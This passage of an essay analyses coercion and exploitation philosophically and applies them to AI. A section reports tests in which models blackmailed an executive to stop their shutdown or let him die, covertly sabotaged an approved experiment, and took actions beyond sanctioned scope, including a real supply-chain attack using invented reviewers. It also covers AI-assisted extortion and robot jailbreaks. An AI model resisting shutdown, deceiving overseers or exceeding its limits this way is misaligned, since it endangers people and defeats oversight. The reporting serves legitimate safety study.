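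Zimmerman thought it mattered more how the person came to be in such a weak position. In his example, a factory owner, A, kidnaps a worker and abandons him on an island beach. The jobs in A's factory there are much worse than those on the mainland. The next day A offers him one, and the worker can take it or starve. In a variation, B, who owns the only other factory on the island, gets to the beach first and makes an equally bad offer. Zimmerman says both men exploit the worker but only A's offer coerces him, because only A prevents him from finding something better.

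More exactly, Zimmerman thinks an offer is coercive if the recipient would rather have it than not, would much rather be in some other feasible situation, and is not in that situation because the person making the offer actively prevents it. This explains the slave case without a moral baseline, because the slave would much rather be free and his owner prevents it. The account also covers less direct interference. Suppose a man takes the life jacket out of a boat, knowing that his passenger can't swim. When the boat capsizes, he offers to rescue the passenger for his life savings. He has coerced the passenger even though he didn't push him in. Zimmerman is inclined to say the same about a trader who quietly corners the market in penicillin and charges a patient an outrageous price. But if an accident destroyed everyone else's penicillin and the trader charged the same price, he would only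 be exploiting the patient.

The usual reply is that the kidnapping, not A's offer, coerces the worker, and that the offer then takes advantage of the kidnapping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this dispute may be mostly about words, since both sides agree about what A did. The reply is still useful because it directs attention to what happened before the offer. Zimmerman considers a dictator who takes away his subjects' civil rights and then gradually returns them in exchange for disagreeable work. Each exchange improves the subjects' position, so an observer who looked only at the exchanges would miss the coercion.

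Some philosophers think it doesn't matter who caused the weakness. According to Joan McGregor, a stronger party coerces a weaker one in a market when the weaker party has nowhere else to go, and the stronger party can influence whether something terrible happens to them and takes advantage of this. On her view, B also coerces the stranded worker, and the buyer who offers the old man half price for his house on the day before his surgery seems to coerce him too. This would make coercion very hard to separate from exploitation whenever the weaker party is desperate. Wertheimer's test can have the same result. If B has a duty to rescue a starving man, then B is proposing to leave the worker worse off than the worker ought to be, and B's offer becomes a threat.

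Many real proposals combine a reward with a penalty. For example, a manager might tell an engineer that she will be promoted if she keeps quiet about a safety fault and fired if she doesn't. Philosophers call such a proposal a "throffer". By the baseline test, the manager's proposal is a threat, because being fired is worse than what would normally happen to her. The promotion makes it harder to tell why she kept quiet, but Nozick's sixth condition requires only that avoiding the penalty was part of her reason. Frankfurt describes a judge who tells a convicted thief that he will go to prison for ten years unless he pays a fine of fifty dollars. The judge is threatening him with prison and also offering him a bargain.

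### Paying research volunteers

Whether offers can coerce matters in medical research, because many studies pay their volunteers and American regulations require researchers to minimise the possibility of "coercion or undue influence". The Belmont Report, an authoritative statement of research ethics in the United States, says that coercion involves an overt threat of harm, while undue influence involves an excessive or improper reward. By these definitions, a payment could be an undue influence but not coercion.

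Many of the people who apply the rules see it differently. For *Money, Coercion, and Undue Inducement* (2010), Largent, Grady and colleagues surveyed 610 members of ethics boards and other professionals in the field, about 44% of those they reached. Of the respondents, 76% were concerned that a substantial payment might coerce volunteers. Nearly all (91%) agreed that threatening people with harm for not taking part would coerce them, but 82% also agreed that a payment coerces people if it makes them feel they have no reasonable alternative.

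The respondents answered differently about a particular person. The survey described Mary, who lived in an American inner city and had lost her job. She was invited to join an early trial of a malaria vaccine. Because she needed the money, she felt that she had "no reasonable alternative but to participate". This is almost exactly what 82% had agreed was coercion, but only 24% thought Mary had been coerced, and 17% were uncertain. Most (64%) thought the payment was an undue influence on her.

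One possible explanation is that the story made clear that the researchers had not caused Mary's difficulties. If so, the answers support the view that a coercer has to block someone's alternatives, not merely find them already blocked. But the part of the survey about Mary doesn't settle whether this view is right, because respondents may have preferred the milder of two labels when both were available.

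Wertheimer and the other researchers who ran the survey thought many respondents were confused. Discussing the results for a research-ethics organisation, Largent and Wertheimer wrote that coercion always involves a threat, so offers of payment never coerce. *Payment in challenge studies*, a paper about trials that deliberately infect volunteers, reaches the same conclusion using Wertheimer's two tests. It argues that payment makes volunteers better off in one way and leaves them the reasonable alternative of declining. The second point doesn't allow for someone like Mary, who may not find declining reasonable at all. But a proposal is coercive only if it meets both tests, and offering Mary money doesn't leave her worse off than she ought to be.

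One can worry about large payments without calling them coercive. In *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026) worry about people who don't want to join a trial, perhaps because they distrust the researchers, but can't bring themselves to turn down the money. Such people may later feel that the decision wasn't really their own, much like Frankfurt's man who couldn't refuse fame. Critics reply that people take jobs for money all the time. Al and colleagues answer that a trial intervenes in people's bodies or lives, so researchers should take special care to ensure that participation is voluntary.

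Al and colleagues propose a provisional limit of 100 euros on incentives, not counting expenses or compensation for time. They admit that the evidence is thin. In one study they cite, covering five trials, offering £100 in the invitation letter led to a 5% increase in patients who consented. This suggests that most people can resist a sum of that size, though we can't tell from it how the people who were persuaded felt about their decision. Al and colleagues suggest checking whether volunteers who receive larger incentives regret taking part or drop out more often.

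A very attractive offer can therefore make a decision less voluntary, especially when the person badly needs the money. But if we call such an offer coercion, we lose the distinction between giving someone a new option and taking away options they already had. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition would be clearer if it referred to threats instead of incentives.

### Blackmail

Blackmail raises the opposite problem, because it clearly involves a threat, but the threatened act may be lawful. In *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, White (2015) imagines that Red knows about Gold's affair. It might be permissible for Red to tell Gold's spouse, and asking people for money is not wrong in general. But if Red threatens to tell Gold's spouse unless Gold pays him, he wrongs Gold. This is puzzling on Wertheimer's account, because if Gold refuses, Red will do only what he was already entitled to do.

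Several philosophers have held that a threat is wrong if and only if carrying it out would be wrong. White thinks this is half right, since a threat to do something wrong is normally wrong. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee who doesn't hand in his reports, but she may not threaten to slash his tyres, even if he would much rather lose his tyres than his job. A private investigator may refuse to look for stolen jewels unless the owner pays $1,000, but a police detective may not. The demand in each pair is the same, so the difference must come from whether the threatened act is wrong. But some threats are wrong even though the threatened act is not. Besides blackmail, White gives the example of a writer who threatens to burn the only copy of his own manuscript unless someone goes on a date with him.

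White's explanation is that a coercer makes the victim take over a responsibility that should stay with the coercer. A mugger is responsible for not shooting people, but when he threatens to shoot unless he gets a wallet, he makes it the victim's job to prevent the shooting. This also explains why a warning is different. A friend who tells you that Ralph will punch you if you mention his nose isn't refusing to control his own behaviour.

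Red gives up a different responsibility. Telling Gold's spouse would cause a lot of pain and might damage the marriage, so Red ought to consider carefully whether he has good enough reasons. Instead, he lets the decision depend on whether Gold pays him. White compares this with a case in which Red threatens to tell Gold's spouse unless Gold confesses the affair herself. This seems much less objectionable, although Red uses the same secret and makes the same threat. The comparison is good evidence for White's view because it rules out the simpler idea that Red's mistake is using sensitive information to pressure someone.

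Other explanations seem less complete. Grant Lamond thinks the distinctive feature of coercive threats is that the coercer proposes to do something because the victim doesn't want it. But people sometimes do this without needing special justification, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of arranging for a social rival to sit between two bores at a dinner party. Kiener describes a view on which the threatened act in blackmail has an undue connection with the demand, as when someone threatens to report a crime unless the criminal joins a clinical trial. This seems right, but it doesn't explain what makes a connection undue. White's account explains this, at least for decisions that a person ought to make on their merits.

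White's account explains why blackmail is wrong better than it explains why the victim has no choice. If Gold's spouse already knew about the affair and didn't mind, Red would still be offering to sell a decision that he ought to make conscientiously, but Gold could tell him to go ahead. Red coerces her only if she also can't reasonably accept exposure.

The buyer who threatened to tell the whole town that the old man stole from a charity is a blackmailer too. Anderson distinguishes between victims who are vulnerable because of their own bad behaviour and those who are vulnerable through no fault of their own, such as people who must hide their ancestry or sexuality to be safe. He thinks the first kind of blackmail is arguably less interesting, because the victims put themselves in the blackmailer's power. If the old man really did steal the money, he is in this group. But White's objection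 still applies to the buyer. Whether the town should know about the theft has nothing to do with who owns the house, and if the town does have a right to know, the buyer should not sell his silence. This kind of blackmail requires only a damaging secret and a way to send a message, so even a system that can only write text might be capable of it.

### What a coercer needs

Nozick's conditions include a purpose, which is easier to attribute to a robber than to a machine. Apart from that, any would-be coercer who relies on a threat has to meet four requirements:

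1. Leverage: the coercer controls, or seems to control, something that matters a great deal to the target, such as their safety, their income or a secret.
2. A communicated condition: the target understands what the coercer wants and what will happen if they refuse.
3. Credibility: the target believes that the coercer is able and willing to carry out the threat, even if it is a bluff.
4. No reasonable way out: the target can't reasonably accept the threatened harm, and can't escape it by leaving, calling the police or getting help from someone else.

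## Coercion by AI systems in tests and in the world

In a test that Anthropic published in June 2025, an AI model met all four of these requirements, at least within a fictional scenario. AI agents have since targeted real people. Journalists and researchers have described some of those cases as coercion, but fewer of them meet the requirements than one might expect.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

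Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put a model in charge of email at a made-up firm called Summit Bridge. According to Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, the model could learn from the messages that an executive named Kyle Johnson was about to shut it down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. In some versions Anthropic also gave the model a goal, such as serving American interests, that its replacement would not share. Nobody told the model to threaten anyone. In a message that VentureBeat quotes, it warned Johnson that the board, among others, would receive documentation of the affair, and added, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

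Anthropic tested 16 models, and models from every developer blackmailed someone, leaked secrets to a competitor or did something similar in at least some cases. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

The affair gave the model leverage, and the model stated its condition plainly in the message. Johnson would have had good reason to believe the threat, because the model could read and send the company's email. It's less clear that he had no way out, since he had the authority to wipe the model at five o'clock and might have been able to disconnect it earlier. But he would have had to do so before the model could send one email, so I think most people in his position would feel trapped.

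Nobody gave in, so on Nozick's account this was at most attempted coercion. Johnson doesn't exist, but the threat could still count as an attempt if the model took him for a real person, just as a man who shoots at a dummy, believing it to be his enemy, has tried to kill someone. Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real. This suggests that many of these threats were real attempts, insofar as a model's written reasoning is evidence of what it believed. In one sample of reasoning, a model notes that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" and goes ahead because it considers its goal more important.

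Anthropic itself pointed out that the scenario was contrived. It had deliberately left the model no other way to achieve its goal, and it reported that models tended to use ethical means when they had any. It had also put the important facts right next to each other, which may have created what it called a "Chekhov's gun" effect, where a model uses information because it seems to have been supplied for that purpose. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such coercion outside a test.

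These are good reasons not to treat 96% as a forecast of how often AI systems in offices will blackmail people, but weaker reasons to dismiss the result. The April 2024 claim was about capabilities, and a contrived scenario can demonstrate a capability. Chatbots could already write a threatening email. The test added evidence that a model could find the leverage in a set of emails (with some help from how Anthropic arranged them), connect it to its goal, and use it without being told to.

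In *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, a follow-up on much smaller models, Ministral 8B blackmailed in 18% of runs. The rate rose to 68% when its instructions included three extra lines stating that all strategies were acceptable. Two other small models never blackmailed anyone, with or without those lines.

In the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios, Johnson is stuck in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model can cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Seven of the ten models in the chart that Willison describes cancelled it more than half the time. Cancelling the call is worse than blackmail, but it isn't coercion. The model achieves its goal by letting Johnson die, without asking him to do anything or influencing what he decides.

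### What retraining changed

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute most of this behaviour to a gap in Anthropic's safety training, nearly all of which was ordinary chat without tools. When Claude had to act as an email agent, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about badly behaved AIs. One piece of evidence is that, in a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

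The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaves properly. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), this reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the training examples also discussed its values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

They achieved the same improvement with a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. This result is more encouraging because these conversations barely resemble the tests. In another experiment, they trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

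*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. The earliest of these results are the least informative, because Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

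Results for other developers' models vary widely. When independent researchers reran the scenario in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 blackmailed in at most 1% of runs, even when they were told that no human would review their actions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 95% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99%. Telling the model not to jeopardise human safety reduced V4 Pro's rate only to 64%, but reduced the rate of a related model, V4 Flash, from 95% to 10%.

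The scores may be low partly because models recognise the test, which has been public since mid-2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, identified the scenario as a test. A model that refuses for that reason might behave differently in a real office.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other kinds of misconduct in new simulations. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro objects to an experiment its team has approved. It reasons that the team will probably restart the job if it cancels it openly, so it secretly replaces a file to make the experiment do nothing. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. The researchers were searching for failures, so these numbers don't measure how common such sabotage is in general.

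Sabotage of this kind isn't coercion either. The blackmailing model needed Johnson to call off the wipe, whereas Gemini could change the result itself and only had to keep its colleagues from noticing. Agents with more access may have less reason to threaten people because they need less from them.

### The post about Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires a human who understands any new code. The agent researched him and published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and got some facts wrong. It linked to the post in the discussion of its request. In a second post, it advised readers to "Fight back". It then apologised. The agent did all this within 59 hours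 of continuous activity. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's post about the incident.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh discusses the operator's account in another post, also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software, and said that most instructions were a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. A file describing the agent's personality contained the instruction "Don't stand down" and described the agent as a programming god, but also contained an instruction not to be an asshole.

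Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He supports autonomy by noting that the agent produced its research and long posts faster than a person could have by hand. The evidence against autonomy is that nobody can verify the operator's story and that the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. These are one person's estimates, and he was the target, but he sets out the evidence for each possibility in detail.

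Shambaugh wrote that the agent had tried to "bully its way into your software". Lynch and colleagues go further and say that the agent published the post "to coerce him into reversing the decision". But the passages Shambaugh quotes contain no conditional threat. The agent never offered to keep quiet if he accepted the code. It published first, so he could not avoid the harm by giving in.

An attack can carry an implied threat of more. A gangster who breaks a shopkeeper's window doesn't need to explain what will happen if the shopkeeper still won't pay. If Shambaugh had reason to expect further posts until he accepted the code, the second requirement might be met. But the agent soon apologised and, as far as he knows, attacked nobody else. He could also leave the request closed and put up with the post, which he called ineffectual. The post looks like retaliation and public shaming, perhaps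 in the hope of changing his mind, but not coercion.

Other maintainers who have read about Shambaugh might hesitate before rejecting an agent's code, even if that agent has threatened nobody. Shambaugh also worries about a real blackmail attempt. He asks how many people would send $10,000 to stop a stranger from revealing an affair, and points out that AI could find such secrets by connecting details from different social media accounts.

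### Invented reviewers

In July 2026, a different agent tried to get code past another open-source maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, was testing how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It had given them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of its 43 runs.

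In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real public project and invented several people to help get it approved. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one of them posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* adds that the agent used a separate fake account to try to discredit him. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

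The fake identities don't seem to have been coercion, although UK AISI describes them as a way "to pressure the project's maintainer". The agent had nothing to threaten the maintainer with, and the published accounts mention no penalty for refusing. The invented reviewer, much like the invented bidder for the old man's house, supplied false evidence that should have changed a sensible person's mind. Both are deception, which the 2024 division counts as persuasion. The attempt to discredit Demir has more in common with the attack on Shambaugh, but it came with no condition either.

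Experts disagreed about how much the incident reveals about the models. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI going rogue obscures the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, is more worried because agents from several developers keep taking routes that nobody authorised. The details partly support both views. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its limits, much like the blackmailing model that had no other way to survive. But in other runs, agents exceeded their limits even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

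The agent appears to have decided that the people it was targeting were part of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) examined how much this belief mattered. The researchers recreated the moment before the agent submitted the code, in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the summary that the model relied on to remember its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

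After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it carry on, it attacked in every run they observed, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI often showed a similar gap between their answers and behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, perhaps partly because it more often suspected it was being tested.

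Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use them too. Järviniemi and colleagues consider this evidence of motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue.

The finding may also weaken a reason people sometimes give for dismissing the blackmail results, that the model might have known the executive was fictional. If models can convince themselves that a real person is fictional, they might blackmail real people too. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking misconduct in tests seriously even when the model says it is in a simulation. However, their experiments covered only cybersecurity tasks, so they don't show that a model would rationalise blackmail in the same way.

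### Extortion and automated dismissal

The clearest real cases of coercion involve people who use AI as a tool. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, and some demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped choose which data to steal, used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote alarming ransom notes.

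This case easily meets the first three requirements, but whether it meets the fourth depends on the victim. A hospital whose patients' records are about to become public has few good options, while a company that has lost some old invoices can refuse. The criminal coerced any victim who paid out of fear and attempted to coerce those who refused. Claude wrote the threat and also helped to find the leverage and set the price.

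Some AI-assisted extortion predates the April 2024 claim. In June 2023, the FBI warned that criminals were turning ordinary photos from social media into fake sexual images and extorting people by threatening to publish them. El-Sayed and colleagues considered only text, so these cases don't strictly contradict them, but they show that people were already using AI to coerce others.

Companies can also automate threats. Drivers and couriers who work through apps know that software may close their accounts if their ratings fall or it flags them for suspected fraud. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that software had essentially made Uber's decisions to close several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud, and that human involvement was little more than symbolic. A European Union directive now requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account.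 Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

A platform that can cut off someone's income has leverage, and its threat is credible because it does close accounts. Whether it coerces its workers depends largely on the baseline. A platform may legitimately exclude drivers who cheat, but closing an honest driver's account on a suspicion that nobody will explain is harder to defend. However, the honest driver may not know what he has to do to keep his account. In that case the second requirement isn't met, because he can't comply with a demand he doesn't understand. He may still accept every trip to be safe, so an unclear rule can influence him more than a clear one would. Either way, the software is part of the company's product, and the threat comes from the company.

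### Threats in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers to test how they make and respond to threats. The models threatened one another and sometimes signalled intentions they did not plan to follow. Their threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under severe pressure. The conflict escalated faster when both sides found each other credible.

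The imaginary weapons gave each side enormous leverage, and the threats were credible. Most of these attempts at coercion failed because the other side believed it had an alternative, which was to escalate in return. These results are weaker evidence than the blackmail tests of what models do unprompted, because Payne had cast the models as leaders in a nuclear crisis, a role in which threats are normal. But they are a warning to anyone who might ask a model for advice in such a crisis, because a leader who expects threats to make an opponent back down could be badly wrong if a similar model is advising the other side.

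### Robots and physical threats

People can now use machines to threaten violence credibly, although El-Sayed and colleagues doubted in 2024 that AI could do so. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered after it attacked their position with drones and ground robots carrying explosives, without sending infantry. The soldiers understood that they would probably die if they didn't surrender. This was coercion, but humans controlled the machines and made the decisions.

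Language models can also control robots. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey and colleagues got the models controlling three robots, including a commercial robot dog, to accept harmful instructions. A person could exploit this weakness to threaten someone, but there is no well-documented case of a robot threatening someone without being told to.

An AI agent may not need a robot to make a physical threat, though. In the server-room scenario, the model had power over Johnson's life because it controlled the emergency call. If it had told him it would let the call through only if he cancelled its replacement, it would have made the kind of threat that El-Sayed and colleagues thought was beyond AI.

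## Exploitation: unfair advantage in a bargain both sides accept

A coercer has to threaten to make someone worse off, but an exploiter doesn't need a threat because the other person's position is already bad. The exploiter's offer may well improve it. For example, a buyer who pays an old man half price for his house the day before his surgery still does him some good. Because the victim can benefit, it is harder to explain what is wrong with exploitation than with coercion, and philosophers agree less about the answer.

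Most of them do start from the same definition, that A exploits B if A takes unfair advantage of B. (People also use the word without criticism, as when a chess player exploits a weakness in the opponent's defence.) The definition has three parts: A gains something, B's circumstances make the gain possible, and the gain is unfair. Most of the disagreement is about unfairness, but the other two parts aren't quite as simple as they look.

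### Gain and vulnerability

Exploitation differs from other ways of treating people badly because the exploiter gains from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two complaints about hospitals. Staff who insult medical students abuse them, but nobody profits from the insults. A hospital that works its interns for long hours at low pay does profit, so it may be exploiting them. An employer who refuses to hire someone because of her race discriminates against her but doesn't exploit her, because he gets nothing from her.

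The exploiter doesn't have to come out ahead overall. A factory owner who underpays his workers and then loses everything in a flood has still exploited them. It is less clear whether he has exploited them if the goods they made turn out to be worthless, so that he intended to gain but didn't. The gain can also go to someone else, though Malmqvist and Szigeti say in *Exploitation and Joint Action* that philosophers have mostly ignored this possibility. Wood gives the example of a patriot who learns a collaborating official's secret and blackmails him into helping to overthrow a puppet government. Wood thinks the patriot clearly exploits the official, even though the patriot may expect to die in the attempt. So the gain has to include getting what one wants for other people.

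In exploitation, B is vulnerable to A in particular. Vrousalis (2019), in *How exploiters dominate*, explains this with a woman standing under a loose boulder. She is vulnerable to the boulder whether or not anyone else is there. She becomes vulnerable to another person if he has a button that controls the boulder, which is typically the coercer's position, or if he has the only first aid kit, which is typically the exploiter's.

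People can be vulnerable without being poor. Vrousalis imagines a billionaire who knows another billionaire's secret and agrees to keep quiet if the other man mows his lawn for a year. The second man would have plenty of money and reasonable alternatives even if the secret came out. Vrousalis thinks the first man exploits him anyway, though this matters much less than the exploitation of factory workers.

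### A thousand dollars for a bottle of water

Suppose a hiker lost in the desert meets a man selling water. A bottle costs him $1, including the trouble of carrying it there. She would pay up to $10,000 for it. A fair price would be $3. He charges $1,000, and she pays.

| Outcome | Hiker's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No sale | $0 | $0 |
| Sale at $3 | $9,997 | $2 |
| Sale at $1,000 | $9,000 | $999 |

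The hiker gains $9,000 compared with no sale but loses $997 compared with a fair sale, which is how a deal can benefit both sides and still be exploitative. She has a strong reason to agree, and would be furious if a passer-by stopped the sale. She also has good reason to complain, because the seller could have charged $3 and still made a profit. Compared with a fair sale, the seller's extra $997 comes at her expense, though Joel Feinberg denied that an exploiter's gain has to come at the victim's expense.

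All of this assumes that $3 is the fair price. Splitting the benefits of the sale equally seems the wrong way to work out a fair price from the other figures, because it implies that the hiker takes advantage of the seller when she pays $1,000. The total benefit, which economists call the social surplus, is $10,000 minus $1, or $9,999. An equal split would require a price of $5,000.50, and at $1,000 the hiker gets about 90% of the surplus.

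Some accounts of fairness use John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which picks the price that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. If the hiker and the seller each value every dollar equally, that price is also $5,000.50. This rule lets the seller charge more the thirstier the hiker is, which a fairness rule shouldn't do. If the water were worth $1 million to her, the price would be about $500,000.

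### What makes the price unfair

Alan Wertheimer defined a fair price as the one that informed, unpressured buyers and sellers would agree on in a competitive market. This definition gives the right answer in the desert case, because if there were a dozen sellers, one of them would undercut the man charging $1,000, and the price would fall to something like $3 however thirsty the hiker was.

Not all pressure is unfair. Someone who forgot to bring lunch will pay more for a sandwich than someone who remembered, but the shop does nothing wrong by selling them one. A harder problem is that competition can leave desperate people with only terrible offers. Vrousalis describes a person stuck at the bottom of a pit in the desert. One passer-by offers to pull her out if she will work for him for $2 a day for the rest of her life, and another offers the same for $1 a day. She takes the $2 offer, but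 her rescuer still seems to exploit her.

Wertheimer could reply that two rescuers are too few for a competitive market, and that with enough of them the price would fall to the cost of lowering a rope. That reply doesn't apply to a city where thousands of people want each factory job and the going wage is tiny. Wertheimer accepted that the competitive market price might not be just, all things considered, but he thought it might still not be exploitative. Many critics of sweatshops would disagree.

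Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder base their accounts on need and respect. They argue that we should respond to people's unmet basic needs and not treat them as an opportunity for profit. On this view, a deal is unfair if it enriches one side without ensuring that the other side's basic needs are met. This explains what is wrong with a wage that nobody can live on. But if the hiker has decent savings, she can pay $1,000 for the water and still meet her basic needs, and the price is still outrageous. And two very poor people who trade with each other aren't exploiting each other merely because neither can lift the other out of poverty. Need seems better at explaining how bad an exploitative deal is than what makes it exploitative.

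Robert Goodin thinks that exploiters violate a duty to protect the vulnerable by pressing their advantage when they shouldn't. To him, it doesn't matter whether the hiker is vulnerable because she was careless or because a thief took her water. The hardest case for Goodin is someone who relies on being protected. If hikers know that anyone who finds them has to sell them water for $3, some will leave their own water at home to save weight. The duty not to exploit them then makes the seller vulnerable to them. Goodin could make an exception for people who cause their own vulnerability, but that would contradict his view that the cause doesn't matter.

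Wood's definition of exploitation doesn't require unfairness, only that someone uses a vulnerability. He thinks exploitation is nearly always bad, but also that a fundamentally just society could be full of it. One advantage of his view is that we can say the patriot exploited the official without first deciding whether the blackmail was justified.

The main disadvantage of Wood's account is that it covers too much. Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025) describe a café in the desert that sells water to thirsty hikers for about what customers pay elsewhere. The café profits from their thirst, but it isn't exploiting them in any sense that should worry us. Vrousalis discusses a similar example from Richard Arneson, in which the only surgeon in a remote region removes a cancer for a modest fee, although the patient would have given her everything he owned. Wood could answer that this is innocent exploitation,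 like the chess player's. But if the surgeon and the man charging $1,000 for water are both exploiters, we still need to know why what he does is worse.

Malmqvist and Szigeti find accounts of exploitation that combine vulnerability with excessive gain appealing, as in Mikhail Valdman's work. In *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation*, Valdman (2009) argues that the deepest wrong is extracting excessive benefits from people who can't reasonably refuse. This fits the cases of the water seller, the café and the surgeon well. It fits the blackmailed billionaire less well, since the billionaire could reasonably have refused to mow the lawn. It also requires a way to tell when a benefit is excessive, which brings back the question of what price is fair.

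Vrousalis rejects this whole approach. He defines exploitation as "domination for self-enrichment". One person dominates another when he gets her to act because of his power over her, rather than for reasons she would have anyway. A doctor has power over a patient, but if things go well, the patient takes the medicine because it will cure her. The person in the pit accepts a lifetime of badly paid work only because somebody else has the rope. Domination becomes exploitation when the weaker party gives the stronger one more labour than she gets back.

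Measuring exploitation by the labour exchanged can give odd results. Vrousalis considers a billionaire who offers a woman $1 million to sleep with him. He estimates that the money represents about 14,000 hours of average American labour, and supposes that she gives the equivalent of eight hours in return. He therefore accepts that the billionaire may dominate her without exploiting her, unless the money came from exploitation.

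Ferguson's *Are we all exploiters?* (2020) raises a more basic problem. Suppose the rescuer at the pit asks for a fair price. He has the same power, and the person in the pit still has no other way out, but it is hard to see how he exploits her. If changing only the price makes the exploitation disappear, then unfairness seems to be part of what exploitation is. I think this is the strongest objection to Vrousalis's view. Vrousalis could reply that a rescuer who charges a fair price isn't treating anyone as a servant, but then he would be using the fairness of the price to decide who is being treated as a servant.

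Vrousalis replies with a good objection. An ant works all summer while a grasshopper lazes about, and in January the ant sells the grasshopper food at a very high price. Some philosophers think inequality is fair when it results from people's own choices. Arneson sees nothing wrong with the ant's price, since the ant deserves to be much better off than the grasshopper. Vrousalis thinks this excuses the ant too easily. Ferguson suggests an answer, which is that people can be responsible for being in trouble without being responsible for every price someone might charge to help them. On this view, a seller might fairly charge a careless hiker a little more than $3, but not $1,000.

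Structural accounts explain exploitation by the distribution of property, not just the terms of an individual bargain. Karl Marx argued that workers under capitalism own no land or machines, so they must work for someone who does or starve. During part of a twelve-hour day they produce enough to cover their wages, and during the rest they produce value that the employer keeps. This can happen without the employer cheating anyone. Marx's version depends on a theory of value that most economists have abandoned, so John Roemer proposed a different test. Roughly, the rest of society exploits a group if the group would be better off leaving with an equal per-person share of society's property, and the rest would be worse off if it did.

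Jon Elster's counterexample to Roemer involves two groups with equal property who never trade. One group is puritan and works hard, but only because its members enjoy watching their lazy neighbours, whom they believe to be damned. The lazy group would be better off alone and the puritans would be worse off, so under Roemer's test the puritans exploit their neighbours just by watching them. Roemer had added the condition that exploiters must dominate the exploited, but he admitted he had no clear account of domination.

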